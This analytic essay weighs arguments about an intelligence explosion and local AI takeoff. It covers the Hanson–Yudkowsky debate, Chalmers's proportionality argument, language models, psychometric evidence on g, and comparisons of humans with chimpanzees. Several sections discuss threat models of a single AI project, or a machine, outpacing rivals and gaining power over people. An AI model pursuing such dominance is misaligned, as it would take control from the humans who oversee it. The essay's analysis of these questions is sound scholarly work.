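Hanson lists conditions under which one competitor pulls far ahead, including a design that depends on a few crucial choices and early wins that make later wins easier. Leaks and shared standards hold a leader back. He thinks the first form of life on Earth left no trace of its rivals, but that farming and industry spread more evenly because information leaked more. The list is useful because it treats local takeoff as a matter of degree, and because readers can check most of its items against how the AI industry works.

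By 2016 Hanson had fifteen arguments against a local takeoff, which he listed in one paragraph of his book *The Age of Em*. Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces the paragraph in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. Hanson says that hardware seems to drive progress in algorithms, that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses, and that intelligence isn't vastly more productive in research than in other work. A reader complained that the studies Hanson cites are less conclusive than he makes them sound. Two of the fifteen arguments now look weak. Hanson wrote that new AI architectures were increasingly rare and that architecture had mattered only modestly, but a year later Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models.

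A commenter under the 2014 post suggested that a machine could win by asking a better question instead of building better modules. Ignaz Semmelweis cut deaths in a maternity ward by having doctors wash their hands, which required no new tools. Malcolm McLean changed world trade by treating a metal box as the unit of transport. These examples count against the idea that large gains need thousands of inventions, but they don't support the claim that such gains come quickly. Many doctors rejected handwashing for decades, and ports had to buy new cranes before they could handle McLean's boxes.

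### A pool of resources

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, raises a different objection. In *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, he argues that intelligence is a resource for solving problems and need not take the form of a single being.

Drexler points out that the word "intelligence" covers both learning and doing. People call children intelligent for what they can learn and adults for what they can do. Someone who can no longer form new memories may remain an expert while learning nothing. Learning and doing always go together in healthy people, but AI developers routinely separate them. They train a model on selected data, test it and then run many copies of it. Some systems design proteins, others prove theorems, and models can hand tasks to one another. Drexler sees these systems as a pool of resources and sees no sign that they will merge into one entity.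 On this view, "self-improvement" is ordinary AI research in which machines do more and more of the tasks.

This affects the argument about speed only because a system that can't learn while it works has to wait for the next round of training to benefit from what it has found out. Otherwise Drexler's point is about who acts, not how fast, since a company that controlled a large enough pool could also do a year's work before anyone responded. Drexler grants that powerful agents are possible, but he expects them to add surprisingly little because other arrangements can do the same work. That looks doubtful now that developers have put a great deal of effort into agents and customers pay for them.

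### A few insights

A 2023 essay, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, collects and scores both men's predictions from the debate's roughly 700 pages. It quotes Yudkowsky as estimating that "about ten" insights separated existing AI from superhuman AI, though he thought one or two important ones might be enough.

He expected these insights to apply across domains. He thought building an AI that matched people at biological research and nothing else would be like having an economy that could make toasters but no dishwashers or light bulbs. A biologist forms hypotheses, makes long-range plans and reasons with abstract ideas, and a machine that could do those things could learn many other jobs. This is a direct argument for step 2, the claim that one thing drives performance everywhere.

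Two further beliefs led him to expect that a broadly able AI would bring about a *local* takeoff. He thought that with the right program, a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person's, so a project with such a program wouldn't have to buy more hardware or wait for it to arrive. He also thought that AIs would find it hard to share what they learned, so the gains would stay with whoever made them. If two AIs each see an apple for the first time and form their own concepts of it, their later thoughts about apples are in effect in different languages.

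*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* describes the underlying disagreement as a choice between two models. General intelligence is "compact" if one efficient method works for most real problems, so that someone who improves in the right way at predicting the weather also gets better at predicting prices. It is an "ensemble" if it combines many narrow methods, each of which has to learn its own domain.

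The human brain offers evidence for both sides. Damage to one region can leave an adult unable to tell faces apart but still able to recognise objects, and a few people have the opposite problem. That suggests the brain has separate modules. But in people born blind, the region that normally handles vision can take on other work, such as reading braille, so the same kind of tissue seems able to learn different jobs.

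So a mind may contain thousands of modules even though a single learning process built them all. Hanson's argument doesn't distinguish the number of modules from the number of processes that built them. Suppose a system has a thousand modules, and an engineer needs a week to make one of them 10 percent better. Improving them all by hand takes a thousand weeks. But if one training procedure produces every module, a week spent on the procedure might improve all thousand at the next training run. Whether a mind with many modules has a single place to improve therefore depends on where the modules come from. The training run still takes time and hardware, no matter how clever the engineer is.

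### Chalmers's version without intelligence

Chalmers gives a version of the explosion argument that doesn't use the word "intelligence". It requires only one capacity, G, that helps to create more of itself, and another, H, that people care about and that increases with G. G might be programming ability, and H might be skill at designing drugs.

G has to be self-amplifying, which means that two conditions hold. First, people can build a system with more G than they have. Second, from that point on, any increase in a system's G brings at least a proportionate increase in the highest G that the system can build (the proportionality thesis).

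H only has to follow G "loosely", meaning that for any level of H, some level of G must guarantee it. "Strict" tracking would require H to rise at least in proportion to G. Chalmers allows, for example, that a hundredfold increase in H might take a thousandfold increase in G. With gains of 10 percent per generation, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations and a thousandfold increase 73.

The proof gives the number of generations but not how long each one lasts. Seventy-three generations would take about ten weeks if each lasted a day, and about six years if each lasted a month.

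Loose tracking is also a very weak condition. Suppose G is programming ability and H is its base-10 logarithm. A thousandfold gain in G, from 10 to 10,000, then only quadruples H, from 1 to 4. If H has a ceiling, it doesn't track G even loosely. The chemists who must wait thirty days for each crystal hit such a ceiling, because no amount of programming skill shortens the wait. Step 3 would need strict tracking, with H as results per unit of time, and Chalmers doesn't claim that.

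He does make it easier for H to follow in two ways. First, the link between G and H needs to hold only in some type of system that designers can keep building, so a few counterexamples in other types don't matter. Second, H may follow indirectly. A brilliant programmer who negotiates badly might still write a program that negotiates well, so G would track the capacity to create systems with H. This answers the bundle view well, because it lets abilities grow together even when no single mind has them all. But the programmer would need records of negotiations to learn from, or people to practise on, and faster programming wouldn't shorten the time it takes to get them.

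It is uncertain whether any capacity amplifies itself for long. Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average person as evidence that one might. He suggests that the gap in their design ability was fairly small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. This is a single striking case, and Turing also drew on a good deal of earlier mathematics.

Thorstad collects evidence that good ideas become harder to find. Engineers doubled the capacity of computer chips about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of the research behind those doublings fell by a factor of eighteen. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. A programmer who is 10 percent better may therefore face a problem that has become more than 10 percent harder.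 But these figures come from fields where the researchers' brains stayed much the same, so they don't show what would happen if the researchers improved too.

A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences parodied the argument for an intelligence explosion. A "superteacher" who surpasses all existing teachers could teach even better teachers, leading to a teaching explosion. Nobody expects this, partly because a teacher who is 10 percent better doesn't produce pupils who teach 10 percent better, and partly because human brains limit what pupils can absorb. An AI designer can change the system that learns as well as what it is taught. That may get around the second problem, but it isn't obvious that it gets around the first.

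### AlphaGo Zero and language models

In October 2017 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go in three days by playing against itself, without using records of human games. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky treated this as evidence against Hanson. Players had built up their knowledge of Go over centuries, and the program did better without any of it. Its design was also simpler than its predecessor's, and a single laboratory had pulled ahead without assembling parts from a market of suppliers.

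Hanson thought the evidence was weak, because his view had always allowed narrow tools to improve quickly, and Go is narrow. After an earlier version of AlphaGo, he had written in *How Different AGI Software* that a single innovation can sometimes matter a lot, but that most value comes from many small ones. He said one should look at how complex existing broad systems are to find out whether broad systems need to be complex.

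AlphaGo Zero also learned quickly partly because a computer can simulate a whole game of Go and determine the winner at once. The program could therefore play millions of games in those three days without waiting for results from the outside world. StarCraft II, where players can't see the whole map, was harder, and DeepMind's program for it needed human games to get started.

A Go timeline from the University of Alberta lists the next step in December 2017, when AlphaZero taught itself Go, chess and shogi. The training method turned out to be general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the version that played chess couldn't play shogi.

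Language models later provided the broad systems that Hanson had asked for. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on the LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's essay, noted that much of it also fitted GPT-2 and GPT-3. These models used a simple, standard transformer and a lot of computing power, and they beat many specialised programs at the tasks those programs were built for, often after seeing only a few examples. One procedure, learning to predict the next piece of text, had produced their skills in translation, grammar and programming, without anyone writing a separate module for each. This is strong evidence for Yudkowsky's view that there is one place to improve many abilities.

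Scott Alexander argues in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) that intelligence, like strength, is a bundle of correlated abilities. It makes sense to say that Mike Tyson is stronger than somebody's grandmother, even if nobody can say whether he is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger. The "bitter lesson" of the title is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's name for a pattern in AI research, in which general methods with more computing power and data keep outperforming clever attempts to program understanding by hand.

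Alexander says that this makes an intelligence explosion a coherent idea but does not show that one will happen. His argument also helps Hanson. If progress comes from computing power and data, as the bitter lesson holds, then it requires things that cost money, take time to assemble and are hard to hide. That conflicts with the idea of a mind that fits on a 1996 desktop.

### Scoring the predictions

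For each prediction, the middle column below gives the 2023 essay's verdict on whose followers would have been more surprised by what happened.

| Yudkowsky's side of the prediction | Who did better | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, won't lead to machine intelligence | Yudkowsky | Whether people can build broad ability piece by piece |
| AI will arrive before computer copies of human brains | Yudkowsky, slightly | Neither breadth nor speed |
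| AIs won't easily share what they have learned | Hanson | Whether gains stay with one project |
| Improvements to one AI won't help others much | Hanson | Whether gains stay with one project |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson | How fast and how quietly a project can grow |
| With the right design, human knowledge matters little | Unclear | Whether a project can start from almost nothing |
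| A few big insights lead to human-level AI | Hanson, on one reading | Whether there is one place to improve |

The essay concludes that Hanson did a little better overall. Its verdict on computing power is the best supported. Between 2012 and 2020, the computing power used for training doubled about every six months, and results nearly always improved because of the larger runs. Human knowledge also mattered more for language models than for Go, since developers trained the models on a large share of everything people have written. Google's report on its PaLM 2 model lists eighteen authors for the data section, more than for the architecture section.

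Who won on each question is more informative than the overall tally. Hanson won on whether gains spread between projects. Yudkowsky won on Cyc, which Hanson had called promising and which was the clearest test of building a mind from separately made pieces. The last row could support either side. Altman has described GPT-4 as a hundred small improvements on GPT-3, which seems to fit Hanson's view, but its simple architecture and broad abilities seem to fit Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky has since said that he argued for this kind of breadth in the debate, against Hanson's expectation that each domain would need its own training. The essay reports that a search of the book didn't find the passage he described.

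One commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* divided the credit in a way that seems fairer than the tally. The commenter counted very general architectures and the early arrival of capable AI as points for Yudkowsky, and the importance of computing power, huge investments and large companies selling to the whole world as points for Hanson. The commenter would also give Yudkowsky the third row, because developers mostly retrain AI systems from scratch. Another commenter agreed, arguing that two language models can't simply exchange their internal representations.

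Events since 2023 have strengthened both halves of the split. The essay put off judging Yudkowsky's toaster prediction because no AI could yet carry out long-range plans. General-purpose language models that can draft a contract or explain a poem now also work as agents on long programming and research tasks. They also help develop their successors, which makes programming a serious candidate for Chalmers's G. Meanwhile, training the leading models has become more expensive, and several companies remain close competitors. Developers also train new models on the outputs of stronger ones, so skills can pass from one project to another even though internal representations can't.

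### What each view implies for a local takeoff

If Hanson is right about modules, a local takeoff is close to impossible, because a project would have to improve thousands of parts faster than the rest of the world improves them. If Yudkowsky's original picture is right, one team could find an insight, use it on hardware it already owned, and be far ahead before anybody noticed.

The record so far fits a mixture in which one general method improves many abilities at once but needs expensive hardware and spreads quickly to rivals. Whether a takeoff is local then depends on how far ahead the leader is and how fast abilities are growing. If the leader is ahead by a time T and abilities double every D, the leader's ability is 2 to the power T/D times its rival's. A leader with a three-month lead is only 19 percent more capable than its rival if abilities double every year, but about 8,000 times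 as capable if they double every week. Fast enough growth could therefore turn an ordinary commercial lead into the kind of gap Yudkowsky feared.

The need for hardware makes such a rise easier to notice. A project that has to buy chips, rent data centres or break into other people's computers leaves traces, and building new data centres takes months or years. But a project that already owns enormous data centres can make some progress through better algorithms alone before it needs more hardware.

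Hanson's case against a local takeoff also doesn't rule out another form of step 5. Both men expect an economy with machine intelligence to grow much faster than today's. If a hundred companies' systems all speed up together, no single one takes over the world, and each has rivals able to notice what it is doing. But officials who need a week to respond could still find that all the systems had advanced further by then.

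## What tests on people show

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than average to be good at picturing how a shape would look rotated. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) calls it perhaps "the most replicated result in all of psychology". It is the best-known evidence for step 2, the claim that one thing drives performance in every domain. But Hanson expects test scores to correlate even if the mind's modules vary independently, and a psychologist had already used dice in 1916 to show how that could happen.

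### How psychologists find g

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared children's results in six areas, including classics, French, music and pitch discrimination, the ability to tell musical pitches apart. A correlation of 0 between two results means one doesn't help to predict the other, and 1 means it predicts the other perfectly. The correlations between all fifteen pairs of areas were positive. The highest was 0.83, between classics and French, and the lowest was 0.40, between pitch discrimination and music.

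Spearman proposed that each test result depends on a general factor, *g*, that affects every test and a specific factor that affects only that test. To check this, he developed factor analysis, which gives each test a *loading*, its correlation with *g*. If *g* is all that two tests have in common, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings. The loadings are 0.96 for Classics and 0.88 for French, so their correlation should be 0.84, close to the actual 0.83.

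Three tests are enough for a rough estimate of a loading. The estimate for classics is the square root of 0.83 × 0.70 / 0.67, where 0.83 and 0.70 are the correlations of classics with French and mathematics, and 0.67 is the correlation between French and mathematics. This gives 0.93, compared with 0.96 when all six tests are used.

Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the differences in people's scores that g accounts for. That share averages 63 percent across Spearman's six measures, but it is usually smaller in larger and more varied sets of tests. When a group of Scots took the eleven parts of a standard IQ test for adults, g accounted for 69 percent of the differences in vocabulary, 23 percent in matching symbols to digits, and 48 percent on average. Kovacs and Conway put the usual figure at 40 or 50 percent, so at least half of the differences come from narrower abilities, quirks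 of single tests and measurement error.

Spearman's two kinds of factor soon proved too few. Vocabulary and reading comprehension, for example, correlate more strongly with each other than g alone would predict. In the 1930s Louis Thurstone instead proposed separate "primary mental abilities", such as number, verbal fluency and spatial visualisation. But these abilities correlated too, and analysing their correlations produced g again. The psychologist Arthur Jensen, one of g's leading defenders, recounts this in *General Intelligence Factor*.

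Most psychologists now use a hierarchy like the one John Carroll drew up from hundreds of sets of test results, with narrow skills at the bottom, a few broad abilities in the middle and g at the top. Two of the broad abilities are fluid ability, which people use on unfamiliar problems, and crystallised ability, which consists of knowledge and learned skills. Fluid ability peaks at about age 20 and slowly declines, while crystallised ability stays level or rises through adulthood. A 60-year-old editor may therefore be worse at puzzles and better with words than she was at 20, and neither change would be visible in a single score.

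The g that psychologists extract from one set of tests is also virtually the same as the g from another, as long as both sets are varied enough. So for people, the choice of weights that worried Chilson and Schwitzgebel doesn't matter much. Human minds can be roughly ranked, which gives some support to step 1.

Step 2 needs more than that, because factor analysis can always produce a general factor, g, that correlates positively with every test when all the correlations between the tests are positive. Finding g therefore adds nothing to the discovery that the correlations are positive, and the correlations are what need explaining.

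### Thomson's dice

Spearman thought the pattern of correlations proved that g existed. If a single factor produces all the correlations, and one test's loading on that factor is twice another's, then its correlations with the remaining tests should also be twice as large. He had found tables of correlations that fit this rule well.

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that dice could produce the same pattern. *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor* (Thomson, 1916) describes ten imaginary tests taken by 36 imaginary boys. For each boy, Thomson and some students threw 145 dice, and each test score was the total of certain dice. Of these dice, 109 counted towards only one test and the other 36 each counted towards two to five, so no die affected more than half of the tests.

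After 5,220 throws, the scores passed Spearman's check for a general factor. Two versions of the check gave averages of 1.04 and 1.01, where 1 is a perfect fit. Thomson calculated that it would take results from more than a thousand boys to begin to tell this arrangement apart from one with a real general factor. Thomson concluded only that Spearman's calculations couldn't settle whether general ability was real.

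Spearman objected to Thomson choosing which dice went with which test. But Thomson (1951), in *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability*, shows that random overlap has the same effect. Suppose that a mind contains N independent elements, which Thomson calls "bonds", each with a variance of 1 across people. Test A adds up a random share p of them, and test B a random share q.

1. Test A uses pN elements, so its scores have a variance of pN. Test B's scores have a variance of qN.
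2. The chance that both tests use a given element is pq, so they share about pqN elements. Only these make the scores rise and fall together, so the covariance is pqN.
3. The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances:

r = pqN / √(pN × qN) = √(pq)

Two tests that each use half of the elements therefore correlate at 0.5. In one of Thomson's examples, a mind has 108 elements, and one test uses 90 of them while another uses 72. The tests share about 60 elements and correlate at 0.745, which is as high as the correlation between some real intelligence tests.

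Since √(pq) is √p times √q, the result has the same form as a product of two loadings. Factor analysis would therefore produce a general factor, on which test A has a loading of √p, even though no element affects every test. If every test used 40 to 50 percent of the elements, g would account for 40 to 50 percent of the differences, as it usually does in real tests.

In this model, g corresponds to the total of all a person's elements. That total can be used to rank people, but it isn't a common cause of the kind step 2 needs. If one underlying property drove every score, a drug that improved it would raise them all, whereas a drug that improved one of a thousand independent elements would barely change any score. Thomson thought the pattern showed that the mind "has hardly any structure", because it seems that a task can involve almost any combination of elements.

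### Objections to the dice

*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) summarises three objections to Thomson's theory from Jensen and Hans Eysenck, two of g's defenders. First, some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, although narrow tests should use few elements. Second, scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, although the two tasks should share most of their elements, while some tests that seem unrelated correlate strongly. Third, brain damage often harms one ability and spares the rest.

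The last objection assumes that each test's elements are scattered throughout the brain. It is also a problem for g. Kovacs and Conway point out that if people used one general ability for both vocabulary and spatial tests, damage to part of the brain couldn't ruin performance on one and leave the other intact. Yet some patients lose spatial skills and others lose verbal ones. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* defends Thomson's basic idea, arguing that some overlap between tests is inevitable because nobody seems able to make a test that measures exactly one thing.

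Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, argues that Thomson's elements produce correlations only because each one can help with almost any test, so they are really small pieces of g. The share of elements that a test uses is then just its loading on g. On this view, Thomson assumed the general ability that he claimed to do without.

Tredoux is right that the elements have to be widely useful. But whether general ability is one thing or many separate elements matters a lot to anyone trying to increase it, and the theories can't both be right about that. Test scores don't show which is right. *Measuring mental capacity* concludes that the two models are statistically indistinguishable, even though they differ radically on how the brain works. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggests that the geometry of the scores, rather than their correlations, might distinguish them. With few factors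 and many tests, people's expected scores have to lie on a flat surface of few dimensions, but with more elements than tests they can lie anywhere.

Tredoux also argues that the steps of a hard problem depend on one another, so adding more elements doesn't necessarily solve it sooner. This is a problem for Thomson's model as a picture of how a mind works, and equally for step 3, which assumes that more of the quantity always means proportionately more gets done.

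### Abilities that help each other grow

Van der Maas and colleagues propose that the correlations arise because parts of the mind help one another develop, which requires neither a general factor nor shared elements. They compare the mind to a lake. A lake with clean water may also have more fish and more kinds of plants. Biologists explain this by how each part of the lake helps the others to thrive, not by varying amounts of "lake energy".

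Mental abilities may support each other in the same way. A better short-term memory helps a child to learn good strategies, and good strategies make better use of short-term memory. The theory is called mutualism. For two abilities, the growth of the first is

dx₁/dt = a·x₁(1 − x₁/K₁) + a·M·x₁x₂/K₁

Here x₁ and x₂ are the current levels of the two abilities, a is the rate of growth, K₁ is the level the first would reach alone, and M is how strongly the second helps it. The first stops growing when x₁ = K₁ + M·x₂, and the same holds for the second with the subscripts swapped.

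Suppose M is 0.5 and Ann could reach level 4 by herself in both vocabulary and reasoning. Because each skill helps the other develop, she reaches 8 in both. Ben could also reach 4 by himself in reasoning, but 10 in vocabulary. He reaches 12 in reasoning and 16 in vocabulary. He reasons better than Ann only because his larger vocabulary helped his reasoning more. If the levels people could reach without this help vary independently and by the same amount for the two skills, the final levels still correlate at 0.8 across the population.

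If mutualism is right, correlations between abilities should be weak in small children and grow stronger as the abilities have time to interact. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) tested this with 5,200 people aged two and a half to ninety. The general factor became slightly stronger up to about age ten, but much or all of the increase seemed to come from differences in how many subtests each age group took. The study therefore did not confirm the theory, though the paper lists important limitations.

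If mutualism is even partly right, it gives Chalmers a good reason to doubt that correlations found in people will hold in machines. The correlations would come from a particular set of abilities helping one another develop over years of growing up. A machine that acquires its skills in some other way might have a different pattern of correlations, or none.

### Attention as a bottleneck

Kovacs and Conway's own theory is closer to Thomson's. They think most test questions need both specialised processes, such as picturing shapes, and executive processes, such as keeping the goal in mind and ignoring distractions. Many tests use the same executive processes, so their scores correlate. But *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* emphasises that, in this theory, no single process is necessary for every question on every test.

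Their model multiplies the chances of success in each domain, so strength in one can't make up for weakness in another. Suppose a spatial puzzle requires executive attention and spatial skill, and Clara has a 50 percent chance of meeting the attention demand and a 90 percent chance of meeting the spatial one. Her chance of solving the puzzle is 45 percent, and perfect spatial skill would raise it only to 50 percent. If her chance of meeting the attention demand were 90 percent instead, she would solve the puzzle 81 percent of the time, and she would also do better on verbal questions.

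Attention here looks much like a common cause, at least for people whose attention often fails, but it is a poor multiplier. With perfect attention, Clara solves the spatial puzzle 90 percent of the time, and no further improvement in attention would raise that rate. The theory also predicts that tests correlate less strongly in groups with better executive functioning, because fewer of their mistakes have the same source. If so, a general factor found among people could become weaker in minds above the human range.

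On this theory, g results from the correlations, just as a general health score results from measurements of the heart, lungs and joints. Kovacs and Conway (2019) conclude that IQ is an index of specific abilities and doesn't reflect an underlying general one. Defenders of g don't accept that the theory refutes their view, and one published reply is titled *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies, Not Opposes, g Theory* (2016). They have a point, since a small group of processes that limits performance on most tests is close to what many people mean by general intelligence.

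### When scores change separately

Abilities that correlate within a generation can evidently rise at different rates and for different reasons. On tests of fluid reasoning, each generation has scored up to 15 IQ points higher than the one before. Kovacs and Conway report that vocabulary and mental arithmetic scores rose by only two or three points in half a century. But James Flynn, after whom psychologists named the rise in scores, reports that American adults' vocabulary scores rose by the equivalent of 17 points between 1953 and 2007. He attributes this to more people going to college, and the gains in reasoning to people becoming used to abstract thinking.

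In a commentary on Kovacs and Conway's article, Flynn also describes a comparison between typical people and people affected by iodine deficiency, prenatal exposure to alcohol or cocaine, or brain injury. The typical people did better on every subtest of an IQ test. If the harm had worked by lowering g, the gaps should have been largest on the subtests with the highest g loadings, but Flynn and his colleagues found no correlation between gap size and g loading. He adds that this is also a puzzle for Kovacs and Conway, since damage to executive processes should also have caused larger gaps on subtests with higher g loadings.

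Jensen would have agreed with part of this, since he denied that g was a mental process. He wrote that one could discover a process by observing one person, but would have to observe several to discover a factor. Kovacs and Conway imagine the last survivor of a meteor strike, who could still think but would no longer have g, because there would be nobody left to differ from. A lone superintelligence would not have g either, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to put a number for g into step 3.

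### Mental speed

Jensen thought g might reflect the speed or efficiency of the brain's basic operations. If that were right, thinking speed would not be a separate part of the bundle. He also suggested that psychologists could measure g in units of time, which would give a scale with meaningful ratios. That would help step 3 a great deal, because "twice as intelligent" could then mean "twice as fast".

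Psychologists study this with very simple tasks. In a reaction-time test, people press a button as soon as a light comes on. In an inspection-time test, they see two lines for a fraction of a second and say which is longer. Their score is the shortest display time at which they are reliably right. People with higher g scores tend to do better on both tests, even though neither requires knowledge or much reasoning. But the correlations are moderate, and even a correlation of 0.5 would leave three-quarters of the variation in g unexplained.

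The reasons for the link are also uncertain. Kovacs and Conway think that attention accounts for much of it. They point to the "worst performance rule", the finding that people's slowest responses predict their intelligence better than their fastest ones do. If raw speed explained the link, the fastest responses should predict intelligence at least as well. The pattern suggests that people with lower scores lose concentration more often or take longer to recover from a mistake. The condition of the brain's white matter, which carries signals between regions, is another promising candidate for a physical basis of g, but it explains only about 10 percent of the variance.

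So a clever person isn't simply an average person who thinks faster. Speed could still matter, because everyone tested has a brain made of similar cells working at similar rates. The people compared differ by fractions of a second, while step 5 concerns machines that may be thousands of times faster than any of them.

### Knowledge of football

Knowledge is easier to separate from g. In 1989 the psychologists Wolfgang Schneider, Joachim Körkel and Franz Weinert tested how well schoolchildren remembered and understood a story about a football match. Some knew a lot about football and others knew little, and both groups included high and low scorers on tests of general aptitude. Knowledge of football mattered far more than aptitude. Low-aptitude children who knew the game did better than high-aptitude children who didn't.

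This fits the bundle view well. Someone who knows the game can infer that when a player is sent off, his teammates will have more ground to cover. A bright child who doesn't know the rules can't get them from general aptitude, and so has to remember the same events as unconnected facts.

But the study tested children who had already acquired their knowledge, probably over years, so it doesn't show how quickly a bright novice would catch up. In Raymond Cattell's theory, people gain crystallised ability by investing fluid ability in particular subjects. A child with more fluid ability should therefore learn more from the same number of matches, though she would still have to watch some.

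### Jobs and incomes

Intelligence test scores predict how people's lives go, though it is harder to say how strongly. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, calls differences in intelligence important predictors of life outcomes and reports that about half the variance in test scores is stable from age 11 to about 80.

Estimates of how well intelligence test scores predict job performance depend heavily on a statistical correction. Employers tend to hire people with high scores, so a study of employees misses most of the low scorers. This makes the correlation between scores and performance look weaker than it would be among all applicants, so researchers adjust it upwards. Suppose that employees' scores correlate at 0.25 with their supervisors' ratings. The standard correction raises this to 0.36 if the spread of scores was 1.5 times as wide among applicants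 as among employees, but only to 0.27 if it was 1.1 times as wide.

In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier analysts had made this correction far too large, partly by applying it to studies of existing staff where it wasn't justified. Their revised estimate of how well general mental ability predicts job performance was well below the one textbooks had quoted for decades, and below their estimate for structured interviews. Other personnel psychologists replied that leaving out the correction makes the estimate too low. Sackett's group later looked only at studies from this century and found an even weaker relationship.

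This dispute matters to employers, but settling it wouldn't give the multiplier in step 3. A correlation measures how well scores predict performance, not how much performance varies. In a factory where every worker makes between 99 and 101 parts a day, a test might predict output perfectly, with a correlation of 1, and the best worker would still make only 2 percent more than the worst. In another factory, output might range from 10 parts to 1,000 and the test might predict it badly. Supervisors' ratings don't show how much actual output varies. IQ scores don't either, because they only give a person's position relative to other people. An IQ of 150 doesn't mean one and a half times the intelligence of an IQ of 100, and as Michell objected, nobody has shown that such ratios mean anything.

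Income at least has a real unit. In 2023 Marc Keuschnigg and colleagues compared Swedish men's earnings with their scores on tests taken for military service. Average ability rose with pay over most of the range but levelled off among high earners, and the very highest earners scored no better than those just below them. Bernt Bratsberg and colleagues found no such plateau in similar records from Finland and Norway, so it may be specific to Sweden or to the Swedish study's measurements.

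Even a real plateau would be weak evidence that ability stops being useful. The Swedish study measured the ability of men at each income, but the argument about speed depends on how much men at each level of ability achieve. If the most able men often become physicists, and many of the richest inherited a business, the top earners will have unremarkable scores even if every extra bit of ability helps in both careers. Pay is also a poor measure of how much somebody changes the world. The Swedish result does count against the assumption that ability alone determines how far people get.

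### Differences between pigeons

All this evidence concerns differences between people, so it can't show the importance of anything they have in common. Kovacs and Conway give the example of a puzzle in which the solver has to notice that some triangles are different colours. Colour vision is essential to solving it, because someone who can't tell the colours apart has to guess between three answers. But nearly everyone can see the colours, so differences in colour vision have almost no effect on the statistics.

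The same could be true of whatever makes human thought so widely useful. If every healthy person has it to about the same degree, it will hardly affect the correlations between tests, however much people depend on it.

Yudkowsky illustrates this point with flight. Someone who wanted to build the first aeroplane would need to know how birds stay in the air. Measuring how pigeons differ in speed and turning radius, and summarising the differences as a "Fly-Q", would be little help. Every pigeon has wings, so such a study might overlook them. He counts g as some evidence for general intelligence, since IQ would probably not exist without it. But he thinks the evidence is much stronger from the fact that people can both land probes on Mars and prove Fermat's Last Theorem, while chimpanzees can do neither.

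## What comparisons with other animals show

Chimpanzees are stronger than people, but people control whether chimpanzees have forests to live in. Many writers attribute this control to intelligence and conclude that a machine far more intelligent than people could gain the same power over them. Brock (2026) recounts in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* that Bostrom made this argument in a 2015 radio interview, using gorillas as the example. Brock objects that the example gives listeners a picture of helplessness without showing which abilities produce it. Completing the argument would require explaining what the machine can accomplish and how that would give it power over people who oppose it.

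The LessWrong post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* calls the comparison between humans and chimpanzees "pretty compelling" before questioning it. One reason for doubt is that it uses only one pair of species. Chimpanzees are probably cleverer than most of the animals around them, yet they don't control the future of leopards or wild pigs. If power rose steadily with intelligence, other clever species should show a milder form of human dominance. Such dominance seems to have arisen only once, which looks more like intelligence crossing a threshold than multiplying power.

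### Returns on brain size

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees' brains, though some researchers put the figure nearer three. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) thinks most of the difference in ability comes from better algorithms, meaning the methods a brain uses. He reasons that evolution can change the size of an organ fairly quickly, so if a scaled-up ape brain were enough for human intelligence, people would probably have appeared much sooner.

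Even so, he takes the growth of the human brain as evidence against the idea that every further gain in ability needs exponentially more hardware, at least when the design can improve too. In the five million years or so between *Australopithecus*, an early human relative with a brain not much larger than an ape's, and modern people, ability rose enormously while brains grew only about fourfold.

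His other argument concerns energy. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's supply. If a mutation let it do the same work with 19 percent, and extra thinking brought no advantage, brains would shrink and the body would use the saved energy for muscle or the immune system. But as our ancestors' brains became more efficient, they grew. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes cheaper to run, for example, people may use so much more of it that they spend more in total. Yudkowsky infers that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more worthwhile, and that the returns on thinking had not fallen off sharply. Evolution also doesn't seem to have needed ten times as long for each successive improvement. He argues that if blind selection could make steady gains, a machine that redesigns itself should make them much faster.

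Yudkowsky admits that we can infer very little from this about the size of the returns. The returns are also measured in surviving offspring, which are a poor guide to how much a mind can do. The mathematician John von Neumann, his example of the upper end of human intelligence, had one child. A larger brain may have helped its owner leave more offspring by making it easier to follow alliances, deceive rivals or copy a neighbour's way of making spears, abilities that are little use to someone living alone. Among people today, brain size correlates with IQ at only about 0.3, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do.

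### A gap without a scale

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares return to the chimpanzee comparison on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. They agree with critics that intelligence isn't a single quantity. They also accept that more hardware won't always produce a smarter AI, that more intelligence won't always bring more power, and that abilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus. But they see no reason why the bottlenecks should lie just above the human level. Animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, they argue, yet there is a clear qualitative gap between people and chimpanzees, and another could open between machines and people. This seems right, but neither a qualitative gap nor dominance gives a value of L for step 3.

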